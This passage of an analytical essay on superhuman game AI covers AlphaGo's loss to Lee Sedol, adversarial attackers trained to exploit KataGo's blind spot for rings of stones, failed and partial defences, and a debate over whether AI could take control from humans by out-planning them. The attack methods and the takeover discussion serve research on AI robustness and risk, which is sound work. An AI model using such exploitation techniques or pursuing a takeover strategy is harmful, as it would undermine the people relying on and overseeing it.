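Many candidates will be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. To check that a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play the concept's moves and trained it on the examples. They kept the concept only if this student found AlphaZero's moves in new positions more often than a student trained on randomly chosen positions. To check that the concept was new, they tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct *v* better than patterns from human games.

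Four top grandmasters then solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for positions illustrating the same concepts, and solved a new set. Nobody explained the concepts to them verbally. All four scored higher on the final set than on the first, by roughly 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points.

Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 positions per stage, so a gain of 6 points is a single extra puzzle. There was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, so some of the improvement could come from learning that AlphaZero's answers tend to be odd and looking for odd moves. The experiment with the computer student had a proper control, so it is stronger evidence that the examples carry specific information.

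I would not take the result as a sign that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is within human reach.

The filters kept only concepts that a student could learn from a few examples, so the study provides little evidence about the concepts they removed.

### Knowledge that may not fit into an explanation

An explanation of a program's judgement is useful to a player if it is much shorter than the judgement itself and still gives the right answer in new positions. Some of the programs' judgements may have no such explanation. Morse describes KataGo's evaluation as a black box that combines information from every point on the board into one estimate.

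Whether such a judgement can be compressed depends on how much each part of it matters. Suppose it is the sum of 10,000 considerations. If all of them matter equally, a teacher who explains 100 of them passes on 1% of the judgement. But if the second matters half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the top 100 make up about 53% of it. In that case a good book could teach a lot, but a player who also had the remaining 47% would still win nearly every game.

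The evidence from Go looks more like the uneven case. Players quickly learned some large, general lessons, such as leaving a standard sequence early, and the professionals' moves improved. Yet after ten years of study, the best of them still needs a two-stone handicap against AI. Lantz uses the term "Sun Tzu Fallacy" for the hope that a strategy game comes down to knowing the right clever shortcut.

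The remaining gap doesn't prove that the knowledge can't be reduced to general principles, because people can understand a principle and still fail to apply it accurately 110 times in a row. They get tired, and they can't compare dozens of positions to within half a point. Players can also often understand a particular move without having a general rule. They can ask KataGo for the continuation, play it out, and see where the four points went, but this may not help them with the next position.

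Human experts have the same limitation to some degree. A professional can't fully explain to an amateur why a shape feels wrong, and amateurs improve largely by seeing thousands of examples. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study also learned from examples. Shin Jinseo told 김 that AI is something to understand rather than imitate, but long exposure to its games may improve a player's judgement in ways that are not quite understanding or imitation. An experiment could compare players who study explanations of a program's moves with players who only replay its games.

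## Where superhuman play breaks down

A program can outplay every human on average and still occasionally lose a game it was winning. AlphaGo did this in its one loss to Lee, and researchers have since learned to make its successors do it almost at will.

### Move 78

AlphaGo, playing Black, held a strong position for the first half of game four, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). On move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones, a move Michael Redmond called "really brilliant". AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, but its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning, and that estimate collapsed only at move 87. These figures come from Hassabis's Twitter posts, which appear in WFDD's *After three losses master Go player scores win against computer*. He first wrote that AlphaGo "thought" it was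 doing well, then explained that he meant only the value network's output. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

Google put the chance of move 78 at 1 in 10,000. The search runs few simulations of a move with such a low prior, which helps explain why AlphaGo had barely explored it. But AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed high after Lee played the move. For several turns, it searched from a board that included the new stone and still misjudged the fight around it.

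Quartz's *Humanity scores a futile victory over machines in Go* also mentions a series of "strange" moves by AlphaGo. AlphaGo probably played some of them because it counted only wins and losses. When every sound move seems to lose, such a program gains nothing from a narrower loss, so it may choose a move that works only if the opponent overlooks an obvious threat. The fast playouts probably encouraged these moves, because both simulated players often miss such threats.

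Hurley reports in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* that David Silver cancelled the team's sightseeing the next day to look for a software bug. The team found none, and Ioannis Antonoglou, one of its members, told Hurley that Lee's inventive move had caused AlphaGo's trouble.

Hsu (2020), summarising a podcast interview with Silver, writes that AlphaGo had "holes" that showed up in roughly one game in five, and that Silver had predicted it might lose a game because of them. At that rate, the chance of a hole showing up at least once in a five-game match is 67%.

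In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver calls these holes delusions. His team at DeepMind collected 100 positions that AlphaGo persistently misjudged. AlphaZero, trained only by self-play and with no special attention to these positions, learned to judge all 100 correctly. When the team restarted training from new random weights, AlphaZero corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. Silver concluded that self-play finds and repairs its own errors if you let it run.

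Later programs seem to handle Lee's move better. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by a company that sells game analysis, found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. If so, the move won because AlphaGo misread the position and missed a better defence.

But DeepMind's list contained only errors that DeepMind already knew about. A perfect score on it says little about the errors nobody had found.

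### Ladders

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, which was an early sign that systems trained by self-play don't learn things in the order people do. The stones in a ladder zigzag across the board along a path a person can trace with a finger, and a single stone near the far edge can decide who wins.

AlphaGo Zero's network was convolutional, so each layer combined the information at a point with that of its neighbours. KataGo's developer explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that information therefore needs many layers to cross the board and return. He gave KataGo a way to collect information from the whole board in one layer. KataGo's network also receives an input that marks the stones a ladder can capture, so its skill at ladders comes partly from code that people wrote.

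Ju, Wu and colleagues tested the distance explanation more directly in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). They mixed transformer layers, which can connect any two points on the board, with convolutional ones. Accuracy at recognising ladders in human games rose from 59% to 80%. Distance was therefore part of the problem, but the mixed network still got a fifth of the cases wrong.

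### Training a program to beat KataGo

Self-play is poor at exposing an error that both sides share. If Black's network misjudges an endangered black group as safe, White's identical network will undervalue attacking it. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

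The attacker began with random weights and would have lost every game to a full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions. They switched to stronger versions as it improved, and later let KataGo use more and more search.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early and ending the game while behind under the strict counting rules that Go programs use. The attacker won 99.9% of games after using only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues easily fixed this by stopping KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

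They then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took. The new attacker found a much more serious weakness. It places a group of stones, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but misses them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

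The attack also works against KataGo without the passing patch, and searching more helps KataGo only a little:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human in ordinary play. Running ten million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used 600, and giving it more did not help, so it wasn't winning by calculating further ahead.

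KataGo beats human professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs easily beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent a cycle like this because they place every player on a single scale.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player who co-wrote the paper, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

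Other people have used the attack to beat FineArt, ELF OpenGo and several other programs. The trained attacker loses to amateurs and had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker had stopped working, losing all 50 games against a KataGo that used just 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

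In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. They alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers, to find out whether those layers caused the weakness. The new program reached roughly the level of the best humans with 32,768 simulations per move.

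| Defended program | Attack | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
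| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more, whereas the 2022 attack had still worked against ten million simulations. But training an attacker still took much less computation than training its opponent: less than 5% as much for the newly trained attacker, and 26% for the ninth-round attacker.

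In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It then needs to recapture one stone, but the rule against repeating a position forbids it. As a result, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

KataGo is better protected in 2026, but probably not safe. Nate Morse told Lantz in August that the best-known attacks no longer work, but he fully believes many others exist. Wu says much the same in the Go Magic interview. Thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but nobody knows how to make a network reliable on this kind of position in general.

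KataGo moved to transformers this summer, and its developers report that the 2026 networks are stronger and more efficient than the older ones in ordinary play. The change may also help against attacks, but the vision transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason for doubt. Ju and colleagues had more success with their mixed network, which cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% in positions from 24 of the original attacker's games. However, that attacker couldn't adapt to the new network, and KataGo's defences had also worked well until someone trained a new attacker.

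### A missing concept or a rare blind spot

Wu's account of the ring problem starts with how groups survive in Go. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. A group with two eyes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both and can't fill either one first. An eye is false if the opponent can destroy it by capturing some of the stones around it. A common shortcut is to call an eye false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it.

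The shortcut can fail when a group forms a loop. If each half of the group touches both eyes, the opponent can't capture either half, so two eyes that look false keep the whole group alive. Wu thinks the networks rely on shortcuts like this one. People also get these shapes wrong at first, but they usually understand them once someone explains the idea.

The programs may lack a concept that any beginner can learn, and their skill may consist of patterns that usually work. Tseng and colleagues lean toward this view, writing that the best Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes even after training on many examples. If they are right, more examples should help the programs handle rings that resemble those examples, but not others. This is largely what happened, as the successful new attacks changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Humans find all of these variants about equally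 easy to defend against.

Morse takes the other view. To him, KataGo is a very good Go player, every player makes mistakes, and hunting for them is "kind of rude". Rings seldom come up in self-play, so the network had little chance to learn about them. If he is right, the weakness should hardly matter in ordinary games, and the evidence supports this well. The vulnerable networks could still beat professionals, and Morse says that rings played no part in Shin Jinseo's win. Extra training should also remove each weakness as people find it. That has worked against every attacker that stayed the same, but not against attackers that could keep learning.

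Morse also suspects that rings became famous because they are easy to understand, and that KataGo has many other weaknesses that are harder to describe. The gift attack partly supports him. But Tseng and colleagues' attackers were not trained to favor attacks that humans understand, and most of the reliable ones still used rings. Many had started from an earlier ring attacker, which made this likely, but the newly trained attacker in the table had not, and it also learned a ring attack. Rings therefore seem to be a particularly deep weakness in these networks, even if there are others.

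Before most of these results were available, a participant in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo's concepts might be almost right, with a bug or two that training could fix. Or it might make so many small misjudgements that someone could always train a new attacker, however many weaknesses the developers fixed. The evidence so far fits the second possibility better, but attacks have required increasing resources, so enough training might eventually make them impractical.

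KataGo seems to lack a concept of rings of stones, but that doesn't mean the rest of its play is equally shallow, because a player can misunderstand one kind of shape and still judge a whole-board position better than any human.

We also don't know how much self-play contributes to the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect it does, because the weakness persisted after a change of architecture and appears in many programs trained in similar ways. One test would be to train a Go program against a varied population of opponents, including some that specialise in finding its errors, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar. If that program handled unfamiliar rings correctly, the blind-spot explanation would be much more plausible. If it also failed, the problem would more likely lie in how neural networks generalise from examples.

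### Who could have spotted it

For several years, Yudkowsky's claim that people can't spot a very strong program's errors was true of rings. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their attacker found it. Now an amateur who has read about the attack can predict a blunder that the world champion could not have predicted in 2021. People's ability to spot the program's errors therefore depends on what they know about the program as well as how well they play.

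An observer also can't rely on the program's own estimate of its chance of winning. Against the original attacker, KataGo's estimate was above 99% for most of the game, when its actual chance was about 3%. In some games the estimate swung wildly near the end, which might have warned an observer, but by then it was usually too late to save the ring.

Some players also claim to find errors in ordinary positions. According to Morse, Shin Jinseo sometimes identifies a KataGo recommendation he believes is a mistake in commentaries on his own world championship games. Morse says KataGo's remaining errors are mostly small strategic ones, much less serious than losing a whole group. Shin can check a suspected mistake by having KataGo search the move for much longer, but this won't expose errors that can persist through ten million simulations, as the original ring weakness did.

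## Whether long-range planning pays outside games

Long-range judgement wins games of Go, so self-play training could reward AlphaGo for it. The future of a company or a country may be much harder to predict. If so, even a planner far better than any human, however well trained, would gain little from looking years ahead.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then computer scientists at Harvard, expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They doubted that it would gain a large advantage in strategy, so they also doubted that it could take control from humans by out-planning them.

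### Winning at chess is a short-term goal

Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it requires planning on a scale similar to taking over the world, in time, complexity and the number of people or systems involved. Raising a company's market value over a decade is a long-term goal, while winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge and picking stocks for next week are short-term goals. People can judge a bridge design on its merits, but they can't assess a ten-year strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

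By this definition, even move 37 served a short-term goal. AlphaGo's record therefore can't refute their argument, because they already accept that machines will beat people at such tasks.

The line between long-term and short-term goals is blurry. A commenter on the essay pointed out that scientists also follow long programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, but it wasn't obvious that the outline would help until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers have tests that predict whether it will. A reliable early test can thus turn a long-term goal into a short-term one.

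### Why extra skill might stop helping

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow into large ones. Suppose a forecast begins with an error *e*₀ that doubles every *d* days. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some limit *L*, which takes

*T* = *d* × log₂(*L*/*e*₀)

days. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately makes the forecast useful for only 20 more days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20.

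Barak and Edelman argue that companies are sensitive to small differences, as chaotic systems are, though they don't claim that companies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. They expect any forecast to become less accurate the further ahead it looks, until a simple rule of thumb does just as well. On this view, intelligence helps most with medium-range forecasts. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions, which simple rules can answer, and "cloud-like" questions, which nobody can answer.

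But sensitivity to small differences doesn't make everything unpredictable. In Go, one stone near the far edge can decide a ladder and with it the game, yet a value network can still estimate who will win without predicting the moves. Similarly, a manager can know that heavy debt makes a company fragile without foreseeing which crisis will make it fail. So the argument also depends on the premise that useful long-range judgements are simple enough for people to have already learned them. In Go, programs found better judgements than people had learned over centuries of play.

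### The two firms

Barak and Edelman compare two imaginary firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. They think this is the right comparison because people will have AI tools of their own by the time any AI could run a company.

Barak and Edelman distinguish an AI adviser from an AI chief executive. The adviser would suggest a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and give a reason that people can check, such as gaining market share. The chief executive would follow a strategy that has no short justification. As with some queen sacrifices in chess, the only explanation might be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, and the firm would benefit only if it kept following the strategy. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would trust such a strategy blindly, or that it would keep working in an unpredictable world.

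But an AI executive wouldn't have to work that way. AlphaGo searches again on every turn instead of committing to a plan. Suppose two firms each make 100 separate decisions of equal importance, and neither has to predict anything beyond its next decision. If one gets 55% right and the other 50%, the better firm will get more decisions right about 74% of the time. After 1,000 decisions, that rises to about 99%.

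Barak and Edelman can answer that the human-led firm would have the same edge, since its AI advisers are just as good at individual decisions. That is true as long as the human chief executive overrules the advice only when he or she knows better. Chess gives some reason for doubt. They note that teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Nobody seems to have held a major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. They count chess as short-term, so this doesn't contradict them, but it shows that the human's contribution to such a team can disappear.

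Researchers have begun to test AI managers in simulated businesses, but no one has run the two-firm contest with real companies for ten years.

### What executives' test scores can tell us

Barak and Edelman also point to the people who now hold long-term jobs. They use Swedish men's average scores on army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compiled by occupation.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above the average man | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
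|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in that ability, about three standard deviations above average. But the heads of large companies score below doctors, who earn a third as much.

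This is weak evidence about superhuman skill. Suppose that suitability for the top job is

*S* = *r* × *C* + √(1 − *r*²) × *O*

where *C* is the test score, *O* is everything else that matters, and *r* is the correlation between test score and suitability. All three quantities are in standard deviations, and *C* and *O* are independent. If companies hire the most suitable person in every thousand, those they hire average 3.37 on *S* and 3.37 × *r* on *C*. An average *C* of 0.85 then implies that *r* is about 0.25. To get an average of 3, *r* would have to be about 0.9, which leaves almost no room for charisma, contacts or luck.

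With *r* at 0.25, each extra standard deviation of *C* still adds a quarter of a standard deviation to suitability. A system ten standard deviations above the average man in *C* would gain 2.5 standard deviations in suitability, enough to move someone from the middle to the top 1 in 160. Nobody knows whether the relationship continues that far, because no human scores that high.

The scores also reflect who gets the job rather than how well the company does. Medical schools select on exam results and company boards don't, and that alone could explain the gap. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would hire cleverer ones if it helped. But Barak and Edelman also note that people often disagree about how good a chief executive is, which would make it hard for boards to learn whom to hire.

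An army test probably doesn't measure the advantage AI would have, either. AlphaGo Zero became strong by playing millions of games, and no human could play that many, however high their test score.

### A thousand steps to one reward

Even where long-range planning helps, a system has to learn it, and Barak and Edelman argue that the learning signal may shrink exponentially with the horizon. They consider a system that gets its only reward at the end of a long series of actions, any of which may lead to a dead end. If each step avoids a dead end with probability *p*, the chance of reaching the reward after *H* steps is *p*^*H*.

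With *p* = 0.99, the system reaches the reward 37% of the time after 100 steps, but only about 4 times in 100,000 after 1,000 steps. At 1,000 steps, it would need about 23,000 attempts, on average, to get one reward. After 10,000 attempts, it would more likely than not have learned nothing.

Go doesn't have this problem because every finished game has a winner. When a program plays itself, one side gets a reward however badly both play. Longer games still make it harder to tell which moves mattered.

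The result also depends heavily on *p*. When *p* is 0.999, a 1,000-step task succeeds 37% of the time, the same rate as a 100-step task when *p* is 0.99. So a system that first becomes reliable on short tasks has a much better chance of learning from long ones.

Intermediate rewards help too. Suppose the system gets a reward every 100 steps and can restart from the last point it reached. Each stage then takes about 2.7 attempts, so all ten take about 27 short attempts instead of 23,000 long ones. Barak and Edelman object that a company, unlike a game program, can't go back to an earlier position. Without restarts, the system would still get its first reward in 37% of attempts and could master that stage before working on the next.

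A value estimate gives feedback even sooner. At step 900, a system with *p* = 0.99 has a 37% chance of finishing. If its next action leads to a dead end, an accurate estimate drops from 0.37 to 0, so the system can learn that the action was bad without waiting for the end. Once it can judge positions at step 900, it can use those judgements to learn about step 800, and so on backwards. Researchers call this bootstrapping. But the system can't begin until some attempts reach the end, or until it gets useful estimates from elsewhere, such as human examples.

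Rewards along the way can also teach the wrong thing. One safe method is to reward each step by the change in the value estimate, *V*(next state) − *V*(current state). Over a whole attempt, everything in the middle cancels and the total is

*V*(final state) − *V*(first state).

If *V* at the end is the true result, maximising this total also maximises the true result. Most business milestones don't cancel this way. A system rewarded for each new customer can collect rewards for customers who never pay.

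Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will build powerful AI mainly by training it on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. They doubt that learning on the job would change this much. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens, or word fragments, a year. A model trained on a trillion tokens has therefore read as much as the worker would in 500,000 years. (The essay says 5 million, which is an arithmetical slip.)

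They also wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, had achieved very limited success outside games. That premise is now out of date, since developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming.

### Trends that don't settle down

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied that the essay misapplies chaos theory. Many chaotic systems stay within fixed bounds. Their starting point matters less over time, and they settle into a stable pattern of probabilities, much as January temperatures vary around a typical value. Wealth and technology, by contrast, have kept growing for a long time and are still far from any physical limit, so Kosoy sees plenty of room for an AI to plan better than humans.

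The difference matters because growth can preserve an early advantage. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 12% a year while the other grows by 10%, the first will be 1.7 times as large as the second after 30 years.

The authors answered that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. They argued that a simple baseline, such as the past growth rate, captures most of the predictable part, and that the chaotic part is noise in the long run. They added that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, citing theorems about rules that turn a list of yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer.

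Suppose a planner has ten such facts, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. A rule that uses only one fact gives the right answer 90% of the time. A rule that depends on whether an even number of the facts are true is right only 55% of the time, because a single error flips the answer.

But a rule can use many facts without being so fragile. A majority vote over a very large number of equally unreliable facts is still right about 80% of the time, if the facts are independent and each is as likely to be true as false. Noise does much less damage to judgements that weigh a lot of evidence than to plans that fail if any detail is wrong, such as a long tree of moves and countermoves. A value network's estimate of a whole Go board is probably closer to a judgement that weighs a lot of evidence.

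Kosoy thought the claim was suspect without a more rigorous version. She also argued that fast and slow processes affect each other, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to the fast ones. For example, a retailer can't predict next Tuesday's sales, but it can predict that opening more shops will raise average sales. Neither side has a proof that applies to real economies, and Kosoy's argument shows only that long-range planning could help, not how much.

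Another reader objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. That is a fair objection to their title, but in the essay they say only that their claims are more likely true than false. The objection is still useful, because a planner doesn't need to predict the whole economy if it can find a few regularities that its competitors have missed.

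In 2022, the authors said the essay was closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's. It had no postscript in May 2026, which is weak evidence that they still agree with it.

### AI against expert forecasters

Planning needs some ability to predict, and researchers can measure that directly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. If an event happens, the bots score

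100 × ln(*b*/*h*)

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave it and *h* is the probability that the humans gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the humans gave it. Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 for spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives −0.26 for the summer. The remaining gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

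The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a different test. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Their forecasts in the test date from 2024, so the AI systems answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust for this statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using these old forecasts as the baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

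Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters get the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the forecasters tested scored worse than that price and that, after a correction for the large number of tests, none beat it. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than staying close to the market price.

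Even so, AI forecasting has improved quickly. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

These results are for short-range forecasts. The spring questions on Metaculus covered events from January to May 2026, such as Tesla's first-quarter deliveries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted early in 2026 that the questions with known answers tended to be short-range and to have plentiful data, while the longer-range ones had not yet been resolved. So AI has caught up with experts at forecasting weeks and months ahead, but nobody knows how it compares over ten years.

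*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) separates forecasts by how far ahead they were made. Several language models beat prediction markets when the event was still far off, while the markets did better close to the event. If AI's advantage always shrank over longer horizons, we would expect the opposite. But the markets did better near the end because they absorbed late news faster, and the forecasts did not involve anything like a ten-year strategy.

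The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts over about three years, though only by humans. In 2022, 169 people forecast the answers to a set of questions, including 38 that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on these. Expert knowledge may stop helping when forecasting that far ahead, as Barak and Edelman would expect, or the superforecasters' skill may have made up for knowing less.

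Parity between AI and the best humans is equally ambiguous. Both may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or AI may be overtaking humans and still improving. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that social systems have such a limit but notes that nobody knows where it is. If the bots' scores level off near the professionals' over the next few years, Barak and Edelman's case will look stronger.

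### Weather forecasts by lead time

Weather is Barak and Edelman's main example of a system in which extra skill stops helping. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a competition for AI forecasts three and four weeks ahead, which Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Weather Quest*. Teams divide the possible temperatures, for example, into five ranges that have been equally common in the past, and give each range a probability. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* compares the result with climatology, which simply gives every range 20%:

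skill = 1 − (forecast's error / climatology's error)

A skill of 0 means the forecast was no better than climatology. From December 2025 to February 2026, only 7 of 18 eligible teams scored above 0 for the third week, and 7 for the fourth, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026). Most teams would have done at least as well by giving every range a 20% probability.

The best teams did improve on existing forecasts. MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest* describes a system that uses machine learning to correct errors in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Its forecasts had twice the skill of those ECMWF had corrected by its usual method, and it won every category in the autumn 2025 season. The skill was still small, but the forecasts reached so far ahead that little of the starting information remained.

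ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), published on 4 December, explains where such skill can come from. Most information about the initial state of the atmosphere disappears after about two weeks, but some large, slow patterns last longer. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that moves slowly eastwards. ECMWF's new AI model predicts its storm activity about eight days further ahead than ECMWF's physics-based system. Overall, the AI model matches but does not beat that system from the second week to the sixth.

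In these results, the advantage of better methods shrinks after two weeks, as Barak and Edelman expect. But it doesn't disappear, because slow processes continue to shape the fast ones, as Kosoy argued.

Unlike a weather forecaster, a company can also change the future it is trying to predict, for instance by building a factory or buying a rival, and it can revise its plans every week as news comes in. Its competitors can do the same. A profitable pattern in a market can vanish once enough traders have found it, whereas the Madden–Julian Oscillation doesn't change when someone learns to predict it.

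## What carried over to goals a computer can check

AlphaGo Zero learned Go under conditions that few other tasks offer. It had the exact rules, so its search could work out the position after any move. Starting a new game took almost no effort, every game ended in an exact result, and self-play gave it an equally strong opponent. Researchers have since built systems that lack the rules, a full view of the board, or an opponent, but a program can still check whether they succeed. All of these systems could still start over easily, at least in training.

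### Planning without the rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe how MuZero searches without the rules. It learns three functions:

- *h* turns an observation, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers *s*.
- *g* takes such a list and a possible action *a*, and predicts the immediate reward *r* and the next list *s*′, so (*r*, *s*′) = *g*(*s*, *a*).
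- *f* turns a list into move probabilities and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does with a board.

The search works much like AlphaZero's, except that it moves down the tree by applying *g*. To train the functions, the program takes a position from a game it has played and runs *g* through the next five moves of that game. It then adjusts the weights so that the predictions fit the rewards that followed, the values and the search's move probabilities. The training doesn't require the list of numbers to describe the board, so the list can leave out anything that doesn't affect the choice of move or the score.

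MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero at Go, with a smaller network. Small errors in *g* did little harm, even in deep searches, where they could pile up. MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but its learned model was still as good as the true rules in searches of 10 seconds. It also beat the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari video games. Search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and more than about 100 simulations per move added nothing, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

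MuZero did without the rules only inside its search. A computer that had the rules still ran every training game and supplied the result.

DeepMind then tried MuZero on engineering problems. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) used MuZero to decide how much detail to keep in each frame of a video. The compressed file has to stay under a target size, so bits used on a quiet opening are not available for a fast ending.

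A video has no opponent, so the researchers had MuZero compete against its own past results. For each video and target size, the program stored a running average of those results, which improved as MuZero did. A new attempt earned +1 if it beat the average and −1 if it fell short. If both the attempt and the average were within the size limit, the one with better picture quality won. Otherwise, the one that exceeded the limit by less won.

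On 3,062 short YouTube clips, MuZero's files were on average 6.28% smaller than the standard encoder's at the same measured quality. The quality measure is based on the average squared error of the pixels, a proxy for how good the video looks to a person.

In the other problem, a compiler has to decide which data go in a chip's small, fast memory and which go in its large, slow memory, and when. Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game of up to 10,000 steps, with three possible actions for each piece of data. As in Go, early choices can block better ones much later. Their version of MuZero made 33 of 60 programs faster, one of them by 87%, but the average gain was only 0.59%. Combining it with the compiler's existing rules raised the average to 4.05%, which suggests that MuZero alone had slowed some of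 the other programs down.

Comparing the size of these gains with a 100–0 score is misleading because Go counts only wins and losses, so a slight edge produces a win nearly every time. A compiler that is 4% better saves 4%, which is still a lot of money for a company with Google's computing bill.

### Hidden pieces and more than two players

AlphaZero's search assigns one value to each position and looks for the best move. This fails when players can't see everything. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no single move is best, and anyone who always plays the same one will lose to an opponent who notices, so good play means choosing at random in the right proportions. In Stratego, a board wargame in which players can't see the identity of enemy pieces, the right proportions also depend on what each side has revealed. Google DeepMind (2022) wrote that methods like AlphaZero's do not transfer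 easily to such games.

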